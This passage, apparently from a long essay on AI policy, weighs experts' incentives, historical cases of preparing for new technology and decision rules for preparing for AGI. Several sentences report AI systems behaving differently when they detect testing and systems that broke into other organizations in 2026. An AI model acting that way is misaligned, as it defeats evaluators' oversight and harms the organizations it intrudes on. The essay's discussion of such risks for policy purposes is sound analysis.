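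Slow publication adds to the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Transformer that by the time academics get a paper through peer review, the systems they studied are out of date. If new models are better than old ones, the published failures will tend to make current AI look worse than it is. This can happen without any bias, but it gives officials a reason to ask which model a professor tested and when.

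### What believers gain

People who predict that AI will be extremely powerful or dangerous also benefit from being believed. The table lists the incentives one would expect on both sides, but nobody has measured how strongly they affect what people say.

| Speaker | Possible gain from predicting great power or danger | Possible gain from doubting |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Investment, staff and customers | Little, except from doubting a rival's method |
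| Investor | A higher price for shares already owned | A lower price for shares not yet bought, or profit from betting on a fall |
| Safety campaigner | Donations and access to officials | Little, since a smaller danger needs fewer campaigners |
| Academic | Grants for AI research, offers from companies | Citations, interviews, support for another approach |
| Author or journalist | Readers who expect upheaval | Readers who distrust the industry |

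The founders have by far the most money at stake, and Karpf's "load-bearing predictions" help them raise money. In 2025, Read found a more direct interest. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft could legally end once OpenAI developed AGI, and according to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI's board could declare "sufficient AGI" at its "reasonable discretion". Altman couldn't simply announce AGI, because the agreement tied it to enormous profits, but Read thought he might gain from people using the term more loosely.

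Journalists also have reasons to believe. Marx cites the reporter Sam Harnett, who studied how his colleagues covered companies such as Uber in the 2010s and concluded that some of their careers depended on finding the next big thing. Marx also has a stake in the argument, because a newsletter critical of the technology industry needs readers who share that view.

Safety campaigners are a harder case because many of them want less of what the companies sell. A campaigner who decided that the danger was small would undermine the case for her own job, so she might be slow to reach that conclusion. Marx also argues that talk of superintelligence leads to regulation that suits the industry, and that Altman promoted such talk for this reason after ChatGPT's release. Altman could benefit from campaigners' warnings in this way even if the campaigners are sincere. Salvaggio thinks the AI risk community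 is wrong about AGI but says it "is not full of cynics and frauds".

Marcus's critics rarely mention that he might benefit if investors lost faith in relying on language models alone. His reputation would improve, and the hybrid systems he recommends might get more money. An engineer who has spent a career on language models has the opposite interest. Such interests are common in science, where people tend to believe in the approach they work on.

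### How far to discount an interested expert

Motives matter least when a listener can check the argument. Marcus published his prompts, so anyone with access to the models could run them, and his reasons for publishing had no effect on the answers.

Critics look for prompts that make AI fail, while companies demonstrate its successes. Newton keeps a file of surprising uses of AI, which he said usually grew by one or two items a week, and he used it in his essay to show that the technology was real. Marx complained that the examples were overwhelmingly positive and that many of the linked stories did not support what Newton suggested. Neither a file of successes nor a list of failed prompts can show how often AI works. Tests that somebody designs before seeing the results are a better guide.

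An experiment on creative work gives some reason to discount the forecasts of both builders and professional judges. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals to forecast the success of new acts. According to Progress Focused's summary of the results, performers and other creators judged their peers' acts more accurately than managers did, but overestimated their own. Managers did no better than people with no knowledge of the circus and particularly undervalued the most novel acts. By analogy, a founder may overrate his own AI model, while an outside evaluator may underrate an unfamiliar one.

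However, the circus managers weren't trying to look clever, so their mistakes don't show that rewarding criticism makes people less accurate. Berg's follow-up experiment suggested that the habits of the job were responsible, since people who had been generating ideas were more open to other people's. Amabile's results don't show that rewarding criticism reduces accuracy either. Her readers admired negative reviews that independent judges thought worse, so the reward didn't depend on quality, but a badly written negative review of a bad book may still be accurate.

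Motives matter more when a listener has to rely on an expert's word. How much should an official then discount it? The answer depends on how often the expert would express doubt if AI were going to be transformative and how often if it were not. Suppose the official starts with even odds. Let *a* be the probability that the expert doubts if AI will not be transformative, and *b* the probability that he doubts if it will. After hearing the doubt, the official should put the probability that AI will not be transformative at

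*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the result is 0.9/1.1, or 82%. Suppose rewards for skepticism make the expert more likely to doubt even when AI is going to be transformative, which raises *b* to 0.6. The result falls to 0.9/1.5, or 60%. The expert's doubt is still evidence, but it shifts the official's estimate by 10 percentage points instead of 32.

The same calculation applies to a founder who says that AI will transform the economy. If he would say so with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, the official should raise her estimate from 50% to 82%. If the money at stake raises the probability that he would say so when it is false to 0.6, she should raise her estimate only to 60%. An official who hears both the doubter and the founder, knows that both are rewarded for their views, and has no other information should be back at 50%.

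An expert who speaks against his own interest deserves more weight. In the example, the rewarded doubter has a 40% chance of predicting transformation if it is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't, assuming he always predicts one outcome or the other. If he does predict transformation, the official's estimate should rise to 80%. Marcus therefore had some reason to point out in 2024 that the heads of Microsoft and Google, whose companies profit from confidence in AI, had reached conclusions similar to his about the limits of language models. But an official who concluded from their remarks that AI was about to stall would have been wrong. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn about extinction, which is good evidence that he meant it but much weaker evidence that his dates are right.

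Even heavily discounted opinions can add up. If five experts who are rewarded for doubting reach their views independently, the official's estimate rises to about 88%. If four of them are repeating what they read from the fifth, as some magazine writers seem to have done with Bender's argument, the estimate should stay close to 60%. So an official should ask where experts got their opinions, as well as who pays them.

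The weakness of this method is that nobody knows the right value of *b*. The 0.6 is invented, and anyone who dislikes an expert can choose a higher number. But accusing an expert of bad motives can at most make his doubt worthless as evidence. If he would express doubt whether or not transformative AI was coming, *a* and *b* are equal, and the official stays at 50%, where she started. His doubt could count in favor of transformative AI only if he were more likely to express it when such AI was coming than when it was not, and a love of attention is no reason to expect that. Proof that Marcus profits from skepticism would therefore not be evidence that AI is about to transform the economy, nor would proof that Altman profits from optimism be evidence that the boom is a bubble.

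## What earlier technologies show about preparing in advance

Skepticism about AI leaves a society worse off only if the preparation it delays would have reduced AI's harms. Earlier technologies provide some evidence, because mill owners, unions, employers and governments have prepared for large changes, and they can sometimes be compared with others who faced the same change and did not prepare.

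A good test of advance preparation would compare similar places that did and didn't prepare. Most of the careful studies instead compare places that had adopted a technology with places that had not yet adopted it. These comparisons can show the technology's effects, but not what a retraining program or a wage guarantee would have added.

| Change | Who prepared, and how | Compared with | Does it support a causal claim? |
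|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | Mill owners, by buying motors and rearranging plants | Mills that kept steam or water power | Yes, with reservations, for electrifying; only suggestive for redesign |
| AI in American factories | Manufacturers, by building up skills and management routines | Plants that used less AI | Partly, for early losses; their size is uncertain |
| Machinery on the docks | A union and employers, by trading income guarantees for machines | Ports with no such bargain, or a later one | No |
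| Dial telephones | AT&T, for its own network | Similar cities that still used operators | Yes for automation, not for preparation |
| Chatbots at work in Denmark | Employers, through encouragement and training | Workers and workplaces that used chatbots less | Yes for chatbots' effect on pay and hours; weaker for training |
| The year 2000 computer fault | Governments and companies, by repairing software | Countries that spent little | No |

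### Electric motors in old factories

Electricity supplied less than a tenth of the horsepower in American factories in 1900 and almost 80% by 1930, but manufacturers gained little from it for much of that time. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is how much factories produce from a given combination of labor and capital, grew by only 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919, then by 5.3% a year over the following decade. By the late 1980s, computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly, and David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, offered the dynamo, or electric generator, as a precedent.

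The delay had a lot to do with factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand along the shafts. Many owners first used electricity for "group drive", in which a motor replaced the engine but still turned a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. An owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use a single-story building with no heavy shafts to hold up, and stop one department for repairs without stopping the others.

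Cheaper energy mattered much less. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites figures that put energy at no more than 3% of production costs, while moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wages. After the US Government Printing Office switched to electricity, it fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

David and Wright attribute electrification's slow start mainly to old plants that still worked. Suppose cloth from an existing steam mill costs 10 cents a yard in labor and fuel. Cloth from a new electric mill would cost 11 cents, 7 to run the mill and 4 to pay for building it. The steam mill's owner should therefore keep it until it wears out. Somebody with no mill should build an electric one, since a new steam mill would have construction costs too. An owner could therefore believe everything engineers said about electricity and still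 wait 20 years to adopt it.

Other factories waited because they couldn't get electricity or money. Damron studied 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, along with thousands of reports from factories in other industries. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometers away, but factories 30 to 70 kilometers away were not. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, mostly because they had more capital. Nationally, electrification sped up only after 1914, when regional power companies cut their prices.

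Damron also provides the best evidence on whether switching raised productivity. Electrified mills were 12% more productive than the others, but well-managed mills may have been quicker to buy motors. He therefore compared the change in each mill's productivity after it switched with the change at mills that had not switched, and still found a gain of 9%. This method accounts for lasting differences between mills, but not for changes that came with the motors, such as a new manager who bought them and also made other improvements.

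The evidence for redesign is weaker. Mills that ran entirely on electricity gained much more than mills that combined it with steam or water, but here Damron compared different mills, so the all-electric ones may have been better run to begin with. He also had no floor plans, so he infers reorganization because extra machines and power explain little of the gain.

Electrification benefited workers unevenly. Daily wages rose by about 4.5% for the best-paid men in electrified mills and 3.5% for the best-paid women, while the lowest-paid men and women got no raise. A mill owner could prepare well for electricity without preparing the people who carried cotton between machines.

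David and Wright warn against crediting electricity with the whole surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier, so employers had more reason to keep workers and use them well. Their comparison with two other countries also shows that the early leaders in electrification did not stay ahead. The rates below are yearly growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity, taken from series that treat energy differently, so only large gaps are informative.

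| Country | Before the surge | During it | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–1919) | 5.3% (1919–1929) | Just under 2% (1929–1937) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–1920) | 4.3% (1920–1930) | 2.2% (1930–1938) |
| Britain | 0.6% (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–1937) | — |

Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan had gone further than the United States by 1930, using entirely borrowed technology. Countries that started late could avoid the pioneers' mistakes, which is a reasonable argument for waiting to adopt something beneficial. It is a much weaker argument for waiting to deal with a danger, because the pioneers' mistakes may also harm other countries.

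Britain caught up with the United States in electrification but not in productivity growth. David and Wright suggest that schooling was one reason. American high schools had expanded in the decades before the 1920s, and electrified factories needed workers who could read, calculate and learn a series of routines. The schools taught general skills rather than factory skills, so they helped industry prepare for electricity without anybody having to forecast what it would do.

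### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this kind of delay. A general purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, requires companies to invest in new procedures, training and software. National accounts record much of the cost of this work but not what it produces, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. Plotted over time, it dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

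Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 100 machines a year. In the first year of a new technology, ten of them redesign the production process while the other 90 make 90 machines. Measured productivity falls by 10% because the redesign, though valuable, isn't counted as output. If all 100 workers later make 115 machines a year, measured productivity is 15% above where it started, but part of that gain is the return on the redesign.

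After correcting American figures for uncounted investment related to software and computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official estimate. In an earlier version of the work, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) judged that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

Sellers of a disappointing product can use the J-curve to excuse it, because any failure can look like a temporary dip before gains. Distinguishing a failure from a temporary dip requires evidence from inside companies that they are reorganizing and that the reorganization later produces gains.

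*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied industrial AI with the US Census Bureau, using surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021. This was before ChatGPT, when AI in a factory was more likely to mean a camera that spots defects than a chatbot. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. When plant managers were asked what had prevented or delayed its use, 43% named cost and 28% named difficulty finding a use for it, the answer closest to skepticism. Only about 1% mentioned uncertainty over regulation or industry standards.

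Plants that used AI more heavily were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with total factor productivity 1.33% lower than in otherwise similar plants. An analysis that followed firms from 2012 to 2017 found a loss of around 2%. A third method produced an estimated loss of 44%, which should be interpreted with caution.

McElheran and colleagues based the 44% estimate on managers' answers about whether their plant lacked AI expertise. Plants that did not report a shortage used about 8% more AI. If expertise affects productivity only by leading a plant to use AI, the difference in productivity between the two groups is due to AI. In small custom workshops, where expertise made no difference to AI use, it also had no clear link to productivity, which supports this assumption. But because expertise changed AI use only slightly, the estimate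 would be badly distorted if expertise had even a small effect on productivity other than through AI use. The estimate also applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise.

An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of the J-curve in its abstract. By December 2025, McElheran and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that they did not aim for definitive causal estimates. The evidence for early losses is fairly persuasive because all three methods find them. The size of the losses is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1% to much more.

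The later recovery is less certain than the dip. Firms that used AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years, and heavier use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment while the whole sector shrank by 1.5%. However, these figures cover only firms that were still in the data in 2021. Suppose ten firms adopt AI and it has no effect on their growth. Five grow by 4% and five shrink by 4%. If two of the shrinking firms close, the remaining eight will have grown by 1% on average.

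Plants at least 25 years old suffered most of the losses. As they adopted AI, many dropped routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary employees and making sure those employees knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' losses to this. McElheran told MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play." Preparing an older plant for AI may therefore have more to do with protecting what the staff already do well than with buying the technology.

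### A bargain on the docks

Companies that prepared for electrification and industrial AI did so for their own benefit. Workers on the American West Coast bargained for a share of the benefits of mechanization before most of the machines arrived.

In October 1960 the longshoremen's union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Union rules had limited the weight of each load, set minimum sizes for work gangs and made dockworkers handle some cargo twice. The agreement let employers drop many of these rules and bring in machinery. In return, they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that encouraged early retirement and guaranteed fully registered workers pay for 35 hours a week if mechanization reduced their work. They also promised not to lay those workers off. Partially registered and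 casual workers did not get the guarantee.

Productivity on the West Coast docks rose sharply in the following years without mass layoffs. Trade was also growing, so the employers hardly needed to draw on the wage guarantee, and it was never tested in a slump. Labor peace lasted until 1971, when the union began a strike that lasted more than four months in all, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

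The change was more difficult at other ports. New York's dockworkers accepted containers in return for a royalty, but won a guaranteed annual income only in a contract that followed a strike in early 1965. That guarantee became expensive as container traffic moved across the harbor to New Jersey and left many men with no work. In London, the dockers' union refused to handle containers at new berths in Tilbury for about two years from 1968.

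The comparison can't show that the 1960 bargain caused the difference, because it covers only a few ports, and they also differed in geography, trade and politics. The West Coast had one strong union facing one employers' association along the whole coast, which made the bargain possible and might have made the change more orderly even without a bargain. The case does show that people can negotiate protection before a technology harms them, if they can stop work and the other side expects to make money from the machines. It also helps that dockworkers could see the benefits at once, such as early retirement paid for by employers. By contrast, voters rarely reward spending on disasters that never happen.

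### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The strongest evidence on how workers fare when a machine takes over their occupation comes from telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all of them were young, white, American-born women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States, replaced most local operators in over half of the American network with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves.

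AT&T automated telephone switching one city at a time, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities before and after the change with similar cities that still had operators. The main sample has 2,846 cities, of which 261 had started converting by 1940. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

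Ten years later, the women who had these jobs when their city converted were less likely than comparable women to have any job, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow the operators from one census to the next, even when they married and changed their names. The two compared these women with working women of the same age, marital status and neighborhood, and with operators in cities that had not converted.

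Young women who came of age later did better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them found work as typists, secretaries or restaurant staff. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that these women had pushed other groups out of the jobs, or that wages had dropped much. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that local businesses found uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

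Employment and schooling had followed similar paths in both sets of cities before the change, so the comparison supports a causal claim about automation. It does not show the effect of preparation, because Feigenbaum and Gross did not compare operators who got help with those who didn't. If anything, the younger women's experience suggests that a local economy can adjust to a shock without a plan, but that people already in the job need one.

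A technology that removed ten times as many jobs, or arrived in a recession, might leave later generations worse off as well. Operators made up about 2% of employed women in this age group, so losing 50% to 80% of those jobs removed only 1% to 1.6% of the group's employment. In cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the losses seem to have outweighed the new jobs.

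Slow adoption also helped. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching with technology developed in the 1880s. Operators were tied into almost everything else the company did, so it could not replace them without changing the rest of the business. The delay gave a teenager in 1925 time to choose another occupation, but a 35-year-old woman who had spent her working life at a switchboard had fewer choices. If AI spreads more slowly than its makers expect, the extra time will mostly benefit people who have not yet chosen a career.

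### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

A Danish study gives early evidence of how employers are preparing for present-day AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. Most employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and many offered training or ran their own chatbots.

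This preparation seems to have achieved what the employers intended. Where employers invested in chatbots, more people used them, gaps between demographic groups narrowed, and workers benefited more from them. But employers chose whether to prepare, so some of the difference may reflect enthusiastic staff who asked for training.

Using chatbots made no visible difference to Danish workers' pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings between people who took up chatbots and people who didn't over the same period. An updated abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports no effect after two years and rules out any average effect larger than 2%, which is $1,200 a year for somebody earning $60,000. The result was the same for heavy users, early-career jobs and workplaces that had invested substantially. It also held in occupations with flexible pay,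 so rigid wage agreements are unlikely to be hiding a large change.

The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), still finds no effect but puts more stress on underlying changes. Workers report being more productive, new tasks related to AI are widespread, and some workers have switched occupations. A skeptic can read these results as evidence that chatbots do not matter much, and an enthusiast can read them as the flat part of a J-curve. Two years of data are too few to show which is right.

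The lesson about preparation is more modest. Training helped people use a tool, but no job losses had happened, so it could not have protected anyone from them. In a few years, the Danish records may show whether workers with more training keep their jobs if AI improves, or whether they merely helped their employers learn to do without them.

### The year 2000 fault

Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so 1999 was 99 and 2000 would be 00, which a computer might read as 1900. A bank could miscalculate interest, and a hospital could get a patient's age wrong. Governments and companies knew the deadline years ahead and spent heavily to meet it. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion.

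Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. The power stayed on, planes flew and banks opened. The real failures included one in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them wrongly received low-risk results in screening for Down syndrome. Countries that had started preparing late and spent far less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few reported failures.

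Critics concluded that the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Programmers who had found and fixed thousands of faults replied that their work was the reason nothing happened. Comparing countries doesn't settle the dispute, because they did not prepare separately. When an American software company repaired a product, its customers in Italy got the repair too. Italy and Russia also relied less on computers, and countries that started late could learn from others which faults were serious.

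A hypothetical example shows how this spoils the comparison. Suppose one country's computers contain 100 serious faults. Updates from software suppliers fix 80, and the country's own programmers fix 18 more, leaving two. A less computerized country has 20 serious faults. The same updates fix 16 and the government does nothing, leaving four. On New Year's Day, an observer would count two failures in the country that spent heavily and four in the country that did not. Yet if no one anywhere had fixed anything, the first country would have had 100. The observer would see the same counts if both countries had started with only a few serious faults and everyone had overreacted.

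A better test would compare similar organizations in one country that ran the same software, some of which repaired it in advance while others waited for it to break. It would need to count both the failures and the cost of late repairs. It still wouldn't show how much spending was enough, since the first billion dollars could have prevented a disaster and the last ten billion could have paid for new computers that companies wanted anyway.

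If governments prepare for an AI-enabled attack on the power grid and none comes, skeptics will say the threat was a false alarm and officials will say the preparations worked. The absence of an attack can't by itself show who is right.

Scores for preparedness can mislead as well. The Global Health Security Index of October 2019 ranked 195 countries on how prepared they were for an outbreak, with the United States first and Britain second. Both later recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with far lower scores. That comparison is unfair because rich countries tend to have older populations and count deaths more completely, and the scores look more useful after correcting for both. But an index can list a country's laboratories and written plans without showing whether its leaders will use them or its people will cooperate. Any ranking of countries' readiness for AI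 has the same problem.

### When preparation helped

Preparation has worked best where people knew what was coming. Programmers in 1997 knew which lines of code would fail and when. In the margin formula, *T* was fixed at 1 January 2000, so an agency that needed three years for repairs had to start by January 1997, and no skeptic could dispute the date. The West Coast union did not know how widely containers would be used, but from 1958 its members could watch cranes load them onto ships bound for Hawaii. The first mill owners to buy electric motors knew less. They expected a cheaper source of power, and many installed the motors in a way that missed most of the benefit.

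Even when people knew a change was coming, they needed time to adapt. Old mills took time to wear out, power lines took years to reach the countryside, and telephone operators in their thirties could not go back and choose another trade. General preparation, such as American high schools, sometimes made up for a lack of warning, but it takes even longer, and a government has to start it before the need is obvious.

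Preparation also required someone to pay for it and someone to make sure the promise was kept. Employers financed the dockworkers' fund because they expected machines to save them more than the fund cost, and the union could strike if they stopped paying. Corporations with capital electrified before small partnerships that may have understood the technology just as well. Danish employers paid for chatbot training because they wanted to benefit from it, which may also be why it taught workers to use chatbots and not how to find another job.

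Some uses of AI meet all of these conditions. A company that plans to automate a call center knows which jobs will go and roughly when, much as AT&T knew which city it would convert next. The company could pay for retraining out of its expected savings, and a union contract or a law could require it to do so. A government preparing for superintelligence has no such date, and so far no one can make every developer comply.

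## When preparation is worth its cost if experts disagree

Governments have to decide whether to prepare for superintelligence while their advisers disagree about whether it is coming. A fruit grower faces a smaller version of this problem when frost is possible and heating the orchard costs money. Under a simple rule from decision theory, preparation is worth its cost in either case if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss.

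Let *p* be the chance of the harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of preparing, and *e* the share of the loss that preparing averts. (*L* here is a loss, not the number of years in the margin formula.) A government that does nothing expects to lose *pL*. One that prepares pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Preparing is cheaper on average if

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

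Suppose preparing costs 1 unit and would avert 10 units of a 20-unit loss. Preparing is then worth its cost if the chance of the harm is above 10%. A skeptic who puts that chance at 15% should prepare, and one who puts it at 5% should not.

As with investment, doubt changes the decision only when it moves the estimate across the threshold, which is 10% here. A fall in *p* from 90% to 15% therefore leaves the decision the same, while a fall from 11% to 9% reverses it. The threshold also depends on how much the measure costs. If it cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 1% and both skeptics should pay for it, but if it cost six times as much, the threshold would be 60% and many enthusiasts should refuse too. So anyone who accuses skeptics of preventing preparation needs to say which measure they mean.

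### Whose estimate to use

An official who thinks the two skeptics equally likely to be right should average their estimates, which gives exactly 10%. With more experts, the choice between mean and median can matter. Suppose three experts put the chance at 2%, 5% and 40%, and she has no reason to trust one over another. The median, 5%, is below the threshold, but the mean, about 16%, is above it. The mean is the right figure for this rule because it determines the expected loss. But one extreme estimate can easily shift the mean, so she should find out what the 40% is based on.

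Settling the disagreement between experts would not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if every skeptic on the panel adopted the enthusiasts' view, officials would still have to plan for a wide range of outcomes.

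### AGI forecasts and the cost of waiting

In spring 2026, the same panel's median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

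Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Even on this fairly slow view, AGI within 25 years is a serious possibility. But multiplying two medians may not give the median of the experts' combined estimates. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050. A second gives 95% and 50%, and a third gives 30% and 90%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the experts' individual estimates imply chances of 16%, about 48% and 27% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 27%.

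AGI might also arrive without causing the loss in question. If it has a one in four chance of causing that loss, a 40% chance of AGI means a 10% chance of the loss, which is back at the threshold. Other harms don't depend on AGI, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

So far the rule has treated the decision as now or never, though officials can often wait for better evidence. Let *w* be the chance that waiting shows the measure to be unnecessary. Let *m* be the chance that the harm arrives after an early start would have been ready but before a late start is. Waiting saves *wC* on average and costs *meL*, so it makes sense only if

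*m* < *w* × *C* / (*eL*)

With a threshold of 10% and an even chance of learning that the measure is unnecessary, waiting is better only if *m* is below 5%. Suppose the measure takes 12 years and the government can start in 2027 or 2038. It would be ready in 2039 or 2050, and the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance that AGI arrives between those dates. If an arrival in that period has a one-in-four chance of bringing the loss, *m* is 5% and the two choices are equally good. An official who expects to learn less by waiting should start in 2027. For a measure that takes six months, *m* is probably much smaller, so she can usually wait.

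### The evidence dilemma

How much an official learns by waiting depends on how quickly evidence appears. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Governments requested this series of assessments at a 2023 summit in Britain, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it.

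Part of the problem is that the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. Companies also keep much of what they know private. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A clean result can therefore mean that a model is safe or that it behaved differently because it was being tested, so waiting for more such results would not settle the matter.

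The assessment soon became dated. It came out in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025, and concluded that current systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The attack on Hugging Face arguably did not meet that definition. Still, an official who consulted the assessment that July was relying on evidence at least seven months old.

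Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but several practices they describe would ease the dilemma. Some, such as tests for dangerous abilities, disclosure rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, produce evidence sooner. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that producing evidence should be regulators' first objective. It sets out 15 goals and finds substantial room for improvement in the United States, China, the European Union and four other countries. It also warns that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Casper also contributed to the international assessment by Bengio and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent. But a sincere skeptic has good reason to accept the advice to produce more evidence, since better evidence would vindicate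 her if she is right.

Another practice is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain ability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer would tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, and many of those plans rely on such commitments.

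If-then commitments let people who disagree about *p* agree on a policy. Suppose a pause would cost 5 and avert half of a loss of 20, so it is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of that loss, is above 50%. A skeptic and an enthusiast may agree that a particular test result would put *p* above 50%, even if they disagree about how likely that result is. Both could then support a promise to pause if the result appears. If the skeptic thinks it has a 5% chance of appearing, she expects the promise to cost 0.25. The enthusiast, who thinks it has a 60% chance, expects the promise to cost 3 and considers that worthwhile.

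An if-then commitment works only if the test detects the ability and the company keeps its promise. Bengio and colleagues report that no standardized outside audits of these plans exist, and that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work after their systems had already broken into other organizations. A good if-then commitment would take effect earlier, when a test showed that the systems could do this.

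### What the rule leaves out

Experts who agree on *p* may still disagree about *L*. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how faster AI progress would affect society. METR had found that some people expect the automation of AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be that large. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel was also divided. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. No single value of *L* fits that range. In the running example, a loss of 10 raises the threshold to 20%, and a loss of 200 lowers it to 1%.

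The rule gives hardly any guidance on extinction. As *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls toward zero, so almost any chance seems to justify almost any expense. In a 2023 survey with Vemir Ambartsoumean, Yampolskiy comes close to this position, arguing that a "non-zero possibility" of early superintelligence favors preparing immediately. But *e* may be tiny. A plan that averts a millionth of a loss of 10 million has the same 10% threshold as before. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, as Hubinger said, nobody can estimate *e* for such a plan, and doubts about *e* matter as much as doubts about *p*.

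The threshold for preparing also depends on how much of the loss the decision-maker would bear. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of AI's potential harms would fall on third parties, not on the companies that build it. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the loss should set *L* at 2, which raises its threshold to 100%, so it would gain nothing by preparing even if it were certain of the harm. This is an argument for liability or regulation even if nobody is skeptical.

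Some preparation makes the harm more likely. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but similar tools can help attackers find flaws. A government that expects AI to decide wars may also prepare by financing its own, which brings the danger closer. If preparing raises the chance of the harm by *k*, it is worthwhile only if

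*peL* > *C* + *k*(1 − *e*)*L*

In the example, an increase of five percentage points raises the threshold from 10% to 15%.

A government can also prepare for the wrong harm. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Yampolskiy quotes, compared designing specific defenses against AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Yampolskiy answers that AI already operates in the world, and that waiting is like buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. His answer is stronger now than it would have been in 2015, but Littman's objection still applies to the details of particular measures. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, and such rules may not cover those improvements.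 If a measure has only an even chance of fitting the harm that occurs, *e* halves and the threshold doubles to 20%.

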